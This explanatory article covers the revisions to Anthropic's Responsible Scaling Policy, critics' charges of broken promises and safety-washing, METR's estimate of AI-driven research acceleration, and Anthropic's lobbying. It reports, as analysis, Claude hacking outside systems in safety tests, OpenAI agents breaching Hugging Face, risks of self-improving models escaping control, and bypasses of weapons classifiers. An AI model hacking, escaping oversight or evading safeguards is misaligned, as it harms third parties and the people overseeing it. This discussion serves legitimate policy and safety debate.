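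Press reports made the promise sound broader and firmer than it was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes TIME's report that Anthropic had committed never to train a system unless it could "guarantee in advance that the company's safety measures were adequate". The 2023 policy contains no such guarantee. It required particular safeguards for models that passed particular tests, and Anthropic expected to learn during training whether a model had passed them. TIME's summary is closer to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), which opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. TIME also wrote that the old policy "categorically barred" training above a certain level without safeguards, which leaves out the exception for careless rivals.

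### Changes before version 3

Anthropic had been adjusting the details of its policy since 2024. In version 2.0, it dropped the fixed safety margin in its tests. It also ran full assessments every six months rather than every three, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. If a model reached the level Anthropic had first considered for copying itself and surviving without human help, it would now need further tests but not automatically stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research.

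In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its scaling policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also withdrew its commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. Hubinger had cited that commitment in 2023 as proof that the policy would eventually halt scaling.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2, released in May 2025. The standard, which applies to models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that criminals were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into operation that same month.

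### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

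The two lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of large research teams, including AI research itself. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's chief executive could not get around the rules for using it. Anthropic itself promises experimental security projects, central records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and published reports. It writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. It still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what anyone else does.

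In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has. Anthropic also promises to try to match any single competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

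| Version | Normal rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones, or is about to |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general duty to pause | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

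These conditions leave out the case that worries critics most, in which Anthropic has a close rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. A single such rival is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. Version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this only describes Anthropic's attitude, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

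Anthropic has replaced the old threat of a pause with a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. One goal is to find more ways of tricking its models than are found by the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it.

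Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it argues that rivals pose much the same danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund consider this a real gain because no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way.

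Outside review is the weakest part. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund say that until then Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The company has run pilot reviews, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review, and reviewers have needed its approval.

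By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy and had twice rewritten the threshold for automating AI research, which determines when its promises to delay apply. Under the February version, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In July Anthropic said the threshold would be met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress had doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. Automation that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The difficulty may be genuine, but it also leaves Anthropic to decide, and redefine, when its remaining promises apply.

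### The broken-promise argument

The charge against Anthropic has four premises:

1. Anthropic committed itself to pause if its safeguards fell behind.
2. People relied on that commitment.
3. Anthropic dropped it when it began to bind.
4. None of the circumstances that Anthropic had given as grounds for loosening the policy had occurred.

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest defence. He promoted RSPs in 2023 while at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is accurate for the versions from October 2024 onwards but overstated for the original, which mentioned only an extreme emergency. Karnofsky concedes that readers could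 easily have taken the RSP for an unconditional promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has a good deal of evidence that Anthropic encouraged this reading. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He also quotes a public exchange from 2023 in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy, which made it "hard to take anything else you're saying seriously".

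Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been explaining where the policy's lines were, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user it is committed to keeping private messages private, then changes its policy a week later and hands the messages over. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context but was right in general. Thomas wrote that many staff, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this reflected "pretty poor judgement".

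So Anthropic did make a commitment, though a weak one, because Anthropic could revise it. But it had told readers to expect mostly incremental revisions, and removing the pause was not incremental.

#### Who relied on it

Habryka says the RSP made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic. He also met people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI and assumed that labs could protect their models from Chinese spies, partly because Anthropic had committed to doing so. He believes the effort to secure if-then commitments drew more of the field's talent than any other strategy. Much of that talent went to groups such as METR, whose tests were meant to show when the conditions in those commitments had been met.

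Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas agreed that the commitments had played some role in recruitment, though he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the accusation about laws, saying Anthropic had hoped governments would write if-then commitments into regulation. He declined to comment on whether the commitments had helped raise money.

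This evidence is mostly testimony from people who were already unhappy with the company, but an employee confirmed part of it. Not everyone relied on Anthropic to pause. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that the company ever really would.

#### Whether it had begun to bind

Anthropic (2026) wrote in announcing the new version that it was acting before its models reached levels requiring safeguards that one company might be unable to provide. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, for example, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, so it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

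Karnofsky says that under the old policy, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company extreme damage, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

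His account is a good argument for changing the policy, because a company that dreads a test result is badly placed to judge it. But it also confirms most of the critics' third premise. Although the policy hadn't yet forced a pause, the company expected one and removed the rule that would have required it. Similarly, an employer might promise severance pay if it closes a factory, then withdraw the offer a year before it expects to close. It wouldn't have refused anyone the money, but workers who stayed because of the offer would say it had broken its promise.

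#### Whether Anthropic had a stated reason to loosen it

No rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic wrote that the situation with careless rivals had not arisen. Anthropic used the ordinary procedure for revisions. Karnofsky considered waiting and invoking the exception when the time came, and admits this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also expected that invoking the exception later would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

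Revising the policy instead of using its exception also spared Anthropic from having to press the US government for regulation. Under version 3.0, it must report on any such efforts only if it justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals.

On this evidence, Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, although it followed its own procedure for changing the policy and changed it before the promise required it to pause.

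### Whether it should have kept the promise

Many of those who say that Anthropic broke its word also think it would have been foolish to keep it. Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic paused alone, it could spend a long time unable either to show that its models were safe or to convince others that they were dangerous. The company would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that a company that is ahead in the race can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in future, and has a private document on when one might make sense, but he doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions in advance.

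Williams and Freund reached a similar view after a negative first reaction. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that nobody will follow. They worry most that other companies will imitate Anthropic. Eleven others have adopted safety frameworks since the first RSP, and some might now weaken theirs without adding anything like the risk reports.

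These critics also argue that if the trouble is a collective action problem, the remedy is a rule that binds everyone, and that Anthropic did less lobbying for one than its own reasoning required. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader of Karnofsky's post, argued more angrily that Anthropic blamed the change on a lack of political will after Amodei had spent years telling the public that a pause wasn't worth considering.

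Karnofsky doesn't fully share the official explanation. He writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies don't want everyone to stop, and Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors will rarely apply. He says the upsides and downsides of those promises are both "pretty low". His account still supports dropping the promise to pause alone, but it seems to weaken the hope that rivals will match each other's caution.

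Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about what will motivate Anthropic's staff. Karnofsky compares Anthropic under the old goals to a runner who aims for a world record but would run faster by aiming for a personal best. He thinks public embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet the roadmap. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspiration will embarrass anyone enough. He argues that the old policy worked, to the extent that it did, because people would be furious if Anthropic broke it, and he finds it odd that Karnofsky cites this fury as a reason to make fewer commitments. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the risk reports but feared that, without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

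### How the critics divided

Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP. He asked people to notice that they kept being surprised in the same direction. One LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to take Yudkowsky's word for what he had privately believed, but wanted much better evidence before trusting him as a forecaster, preferably clear predictions written down in advance.

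That request is fair, since anyone can say afterwards that a policy was always empty. Yudkowsky also claimed more broadly that AI companies break expensive safety promises whenever the time comes to keep them. The only exception he could recall was Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind because Google agreed to an ethics board. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards look like at least a partial second exception, since the company promised them in 2023 and put them in place in 2025, though it says the cost was reasonable.

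Habryka says he repeatedly told people, online and at events, that Anthropic would rewrite its security requirements for ASL-4 before it had to meet them, because no company working at that speed could keep out state hackers. Anthropic employees told him he didn't understand computer security. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

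Habryka was right about this, but he called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted people to hold the company to account for having made the promise. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thought that doing so because of the RSP would look as if the company had been caught out by its own rules and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He concluded that if-then commitments were dead and that the community should ask lawmakers for direct limits on AI development.

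Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking the rule later. But he was concerned about trust, and saw the same pattern as in the dispute over pushing the frontier. He expects the company to release its models more or less regardless of what safeguards are available, unless doing so is obviously a terrible idea. If it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong. He wants its employees to say "intending" instead of "committed", because the company has just revised one commitment and could revise others. He also thinks the episode will make agreements between labs, or between labs and governments, harder to reach.

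Some people in the community approved. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement. He no longer considered such an agreement plausible, and thought racing now gave most people alive the best chance of a good outcome.

### Whether it was safety-washing

If safety-washing means using a false safety claim to gain trust, the charge depends on whether Anthropic's claims were false when it made them. A company that sincerely intends to pause and later changes its mind has broken a promise but hasn't misled anyone about its intentions.

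Much of the RSP had real effects. Karnofsky credits it with Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Getting them to work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. Habryka replied that anyone serious could still bypass the safeguards with about ten hours of effort. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which those safeguards did not yet cover. One of the people who had found that weakness said that a later bypass for biological questions took around 40 hours, and that Anthropic fixed it after they reported it. The safeguards are imperfect, but a company that cared only about appearances would probably have built weaker ones.

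The claim that Anthropic would pause is harder to defend. Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs, and that he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of an RSP. His statements would be consistent if, as a LessWrong reader guessed, he never thought Anthropic should pause alone but thought a written promise to pause would push staff to build safeguards. Karnofsky wasn't working at Anthropic in 2023, so his views don't show what its leaders intended. If they thought the same way, the promise was safety-washing even though it produced real safeguards.

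The events of 2025 are better evidence. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 by January. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February. In May, Anthropic issued version 2.2 with the "public commitment" still at the top. Companies are entitled to debate a change before making it, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved this change only very recently. But for about a year, outsiders relied on a commitment that the person leading the work on its replacement wanted to remove, and Anthropic did not warn them.

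That silence supports a charge of safety-washing more than the rewrite does, because Anthropic announced the rewrite openly and accepted considerable bad publicity for it. The rewrite mainly shows that a voluntary commitment did not hold once keeping it seemed to require a large sacrifice. Hubinger and Christiano had hoped in 2023 that governments would make such commitments binding before that happened. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky saw no law close to requiring a pause or any particular ambitious safeguard. Hubinger wrote in early 2026 that people should put less weight on RSPs, because their value had depended heavily on regulation that he now considered extremely unlikely.

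## Whether Anthropic's conduct matches its warnings

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticized Anthropic for nine acts that he thought didn't fit a company that warns of catastrophe, and asked what Anthropic really is. The fifth was the rewritten scaling policy. Amodei replied at length on X and agreed that some of the nine were mistakes. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism "basically every day".

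### The nine charges

Mowshowitz published Calvin's list and summarised Amodei's answers, which fall into three groups.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
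| Version 3 of the scaling policy; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Anthropic needs the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

The business decisions in the first group do appear to predate Amodei's call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, but Anthropic was issuing warnings well before that date. It wrote in 2023 that using advanced AI in AI research could make the danger grow faster. Calling the decisions ordinary also concedes something to Calvin, whose complaint is that Anthropic behaves like an ordinary frontier company. Amodei's race-to-the-top argument is a better answer. If Anthropic has to be at the frontier to do any good, it needs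 the chips, and they are no more inconsistent with its mission than its existence is.

The compliance framework has attracted less attention than the scaling policy, but its gap may matter more. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and a model that speeds up AI research would do so through this internal use. If regulators could enforce only the weaker compliance framework, they could not regulate what the company did with the model during those months.

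The most awkward item is Anthropic's letter to Congress about safety tests in which Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic told lawmakers that this was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. The explanation could be true, since Claude may have mistaken real systems for practice targets. But Anthropic has argued since 2023 that nobody can reliably tell what aims training has produced, so it was in a poor position to offer such firm reassurance.

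Anthropic made the remark about second place after the White House accord on superintelligence. The remark is hard to reconcile with Amodei's concession in November that the race to the top can work for a lab that is not in the lead.

Amodei took responsibility for this last group, but seems to think a company moving this fast should expect some errors. All three errors favoured Anthropic, which looks bad, but Calvin chose his examples to make that point, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

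### What Anthropic says it has given up

Amodei answered with his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the same year at a cost to its business. It supported California's SB 53, at a time when he says regulation was very unpopular, and export controls on advanced chips. It refuses to sell to companies based in China. It delayed Mythos, clashed with the Department of War, published long reports on its models and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei also counted his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which describes political institutions as very slow, and the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. He says the company has already blocked possible attempts to use its models for this purpose.

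In his view these acts "far outweigh" Calvin's nine. Mowshowitz was delighted that Amodei replied in such detail. He agrees that the acts were expensive and doesn't suspect a scheme behind any of them, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act, sometimes in ways the public can't see. A sacrifice a company had to make is weaker evidence of what it would do when it had a choice.

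The lists have no common unit of comparison. Amodei's list is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic doesn't care about safety. But Calvin made a different charge, and a company could do everything on Amodei's list and still build something it believes may escape control.

### The charge about self-improving AI

In November, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) accused Anthropic of acting against its own warnings, in support of a public statement against the company that FLI's own leaders had signed. FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic says RSI could end human control over AI, and it is also handing more and more of its AI research to Claude. FLI concludes that Anthropic is,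 by its own account, bringing on the danger it warns about.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark write that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers didn't intend. They warn that if models build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them". They also consider it possible that the models will be good enough at research to solve alignment themselves, or wise enough to stop. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

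Some Anthropic staff also accept the premise. When Jacob Coxon resigned that month, warning of extinction, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads the company's alignment work and remains there.

Anthropic's defence begins with the claim that its current work isn't recursive self-improvement (RSI), because researchers who use Claude as an assistant still choose the problems and judge the results. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet" and that RSI isn't inevitable. But they also write that the present trend will lead to RSI if it continues far enough and there is enough computing power. The defence therefore holds only if Anthropic's staff can tell when Claude's share of the work is becoming too large, and would then limit it.

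Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, goes further and accuses the executives of having "two faces", warning in public while racing towards RSI in private. Most of his institute's evidence doesn't show anything private, because it comes from documents that Anthropic published, including its share prospectus. The exception is an investor pitch, leaked in 2023, that promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That phrase may refer to the self-criticism in Constitutional AI rather than to models that design other models. The public record supports the simpler complaint that Anthropic openly describes the same process as a grave danger and, to investors, as a competitive advantage.

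### What the company's figures measure

Several numbers circulate in this dispute, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 80% (May 2026) | Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote |
| Over 90% (prospectus, October 2026) | Share of its own code that Claude writes |
| 8 times (spring 2026) | Lines of code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
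| 4 times (March 2026) | Median guess by 130 research staff of how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI |
| 26% (August 2026) | Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code. The two larger percentages don't necessarily show a further rise since May, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. Anthropic says counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects that the staff's guesses were somewhat too high.

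Critics quote the 26% figure most, and readers could easily take it to mean that Claude runs a quarter of the laboratory. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used "leads" for work that Claude carries out under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The share was under 1% in February, so it rose quickly even if the definition is generous.

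*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without changing the result. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself.

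Claude is less impressive at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than what the researcher had done 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

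One experiment supports the company's side of the argument because the research it automated was safety research. Anthropic asked groups of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. If automation speeds up alignment as much as it speeds up everything else, faster research isn't obviously more dangerous. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which much of alignment lacks.

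### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Anthropic supplied all those figures itself. It also let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power and staffing.

Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into a single index. METR compared how fast that index had risen before and after October 2025:

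Speed-up = index points per year since October 2025 ÷ index points per year before

In one year, Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress at its earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The calculation included three unreleased models, which made the change much easier to see. The estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, which left them out, was 1.7.

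The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall judgement is a range of 1.3 to 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, and models may be improving faster on these than on messier work. If progress was unusually slow in the years before, a return to normal would also look like acceleration.

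METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. It also doubted that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have sustained the acceleration, though any of them might have started it, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old rate. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these guesses very little weight because people had answered without much thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

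Most of the work still consisted of people using AI rather than AI working alone, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, acknowledged this drawback but wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap". He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Someone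 who fears acceleration has good reason to withhold the evidence, but doing so also protects trade secrets. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, and so on its independence from the companies it examines.

Even so, the report strongly supports the critics' claim that Anthropic is speeding up, because the company invited the investigation, had the right to censor it, and accepted the main finding. How much of the acceleration comes from AI is less certain.

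### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold that its models cross if AI helps to double the rate of progress. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold's definition. METR's best estimate is 1.9, which falls short of two by much less than the measurement error.

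In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the investigation, read the October findings and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and agrees that the situation is grim, though he had not expected so many experts to be surprised.

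Anthropic's reasoning had been weaker earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support the company's claim about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. For the next review, it gave METR far more data, exceeding METR's expectations. Anthropic deserves credit for this disclosure, which is also how outsiders learned that the company might already have crossed the line. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stands.

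### Whether restraint by one lab would help

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark accept that more time would probably be good, and say they expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. One lab could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who leads without giving governments and rivals a process for deciding what to do. A wider pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued might take the lead.

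Other labs show little sign of waiting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one in late August. OpenAI also hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If only Anthropic stopped automating its research, another lab would probably create the same danger a little later.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Anthropic could object that it would have to stop first. That objection explains why Anthropic keeps up with its rivals, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would speed up, and METR found that the company had roughly doubled its own earlier speed. Every lab can say that it is only keeping up, and a leader that advertises automated research as an advantage gives the others a reason to automate their own.

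In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei attempts a middle course. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals: permanent outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He admits that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He thinks one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

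In his 30 November sequel, Amodei presented the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days as a speed limit on self-improvement, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial as a first step towards it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that during the wait the company may still use a model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model.

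The unreleased models that METR examined suggest how much these waits would delay Anthropic. It finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. At that rate, 60 to 90 days is longer than the typical gap between models, so the legal limit would slow the company considerably. Fourteen days would slow it much less, though no rival had volunteered to wait that long. Neither impressed critics in Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

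The charge of hypocrisy seems too strong, since Anthropic states the danger openly and has begun to give something up to reduce it. The charge of recklessness depends on whether its restraint is proportionate to the danger, whose probability its head of alignment puts above 10%. A two-week wait is hard to defend as proportionate except by pointing to the other labs.

### Lobbying on SB 1047

If one lab can't solve the problem alone, the law matters more, and so does what Anthropic asks lawmakers for. The oldest dispute concerns SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. FLI says Anthropic refused to support the bill until legislators removed key provisions.

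In July 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. It wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes they had carelessly caused, not to enforce particular precautions before any harm occurred. It also opposed creating a new agency to supervise AI companies. Legislators accepted several of its amendments in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

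Anthropic can say that it improved the bill and then supported it more than other leading labs did. Critics in the AI risk community answer that punishment after the event is useless against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. If AI could cause such a catastrophe, as both sides believe, the critics have the stronger argument. But this doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the bill to fail, and a company with that aim had no need to write the second letter.

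### The draft bill of October 2026

Politico first reported on Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text. The government could stop a model's use only if the model posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for an order, and only from a federal court in Washington. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Independent evaluators, paid by the labs, would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat. The bill would replace state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation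 and reporting incidents.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected objections to the bill from Calvin, who was "viscerally angry", and others. Calvin pointed out that officials seeking to suspend a model would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider the harm a suspension might do to the developer. State courts might lose all power to block a dangerous model. Calvin thought the bill would protect the country less well than existing law does, and Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that it would make stopping a dangerous model harder.

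Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, found the draft hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own June framework. The framework said Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and the draft was weaker than that. The draft also took little account of the summer's events. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Mowshowitz noted that even this breach would not have met the draft's thresholds.

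Charlie Bullock, who also follows AI legislation, was kinder, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered. It had better rules on auditors' access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, but it gave the government much weaker powers to write rules and shut models down. It also didn't require auditors to be licensed by the government, and Bullock expected them to compete by offering the labs cheap, undemanding audits.

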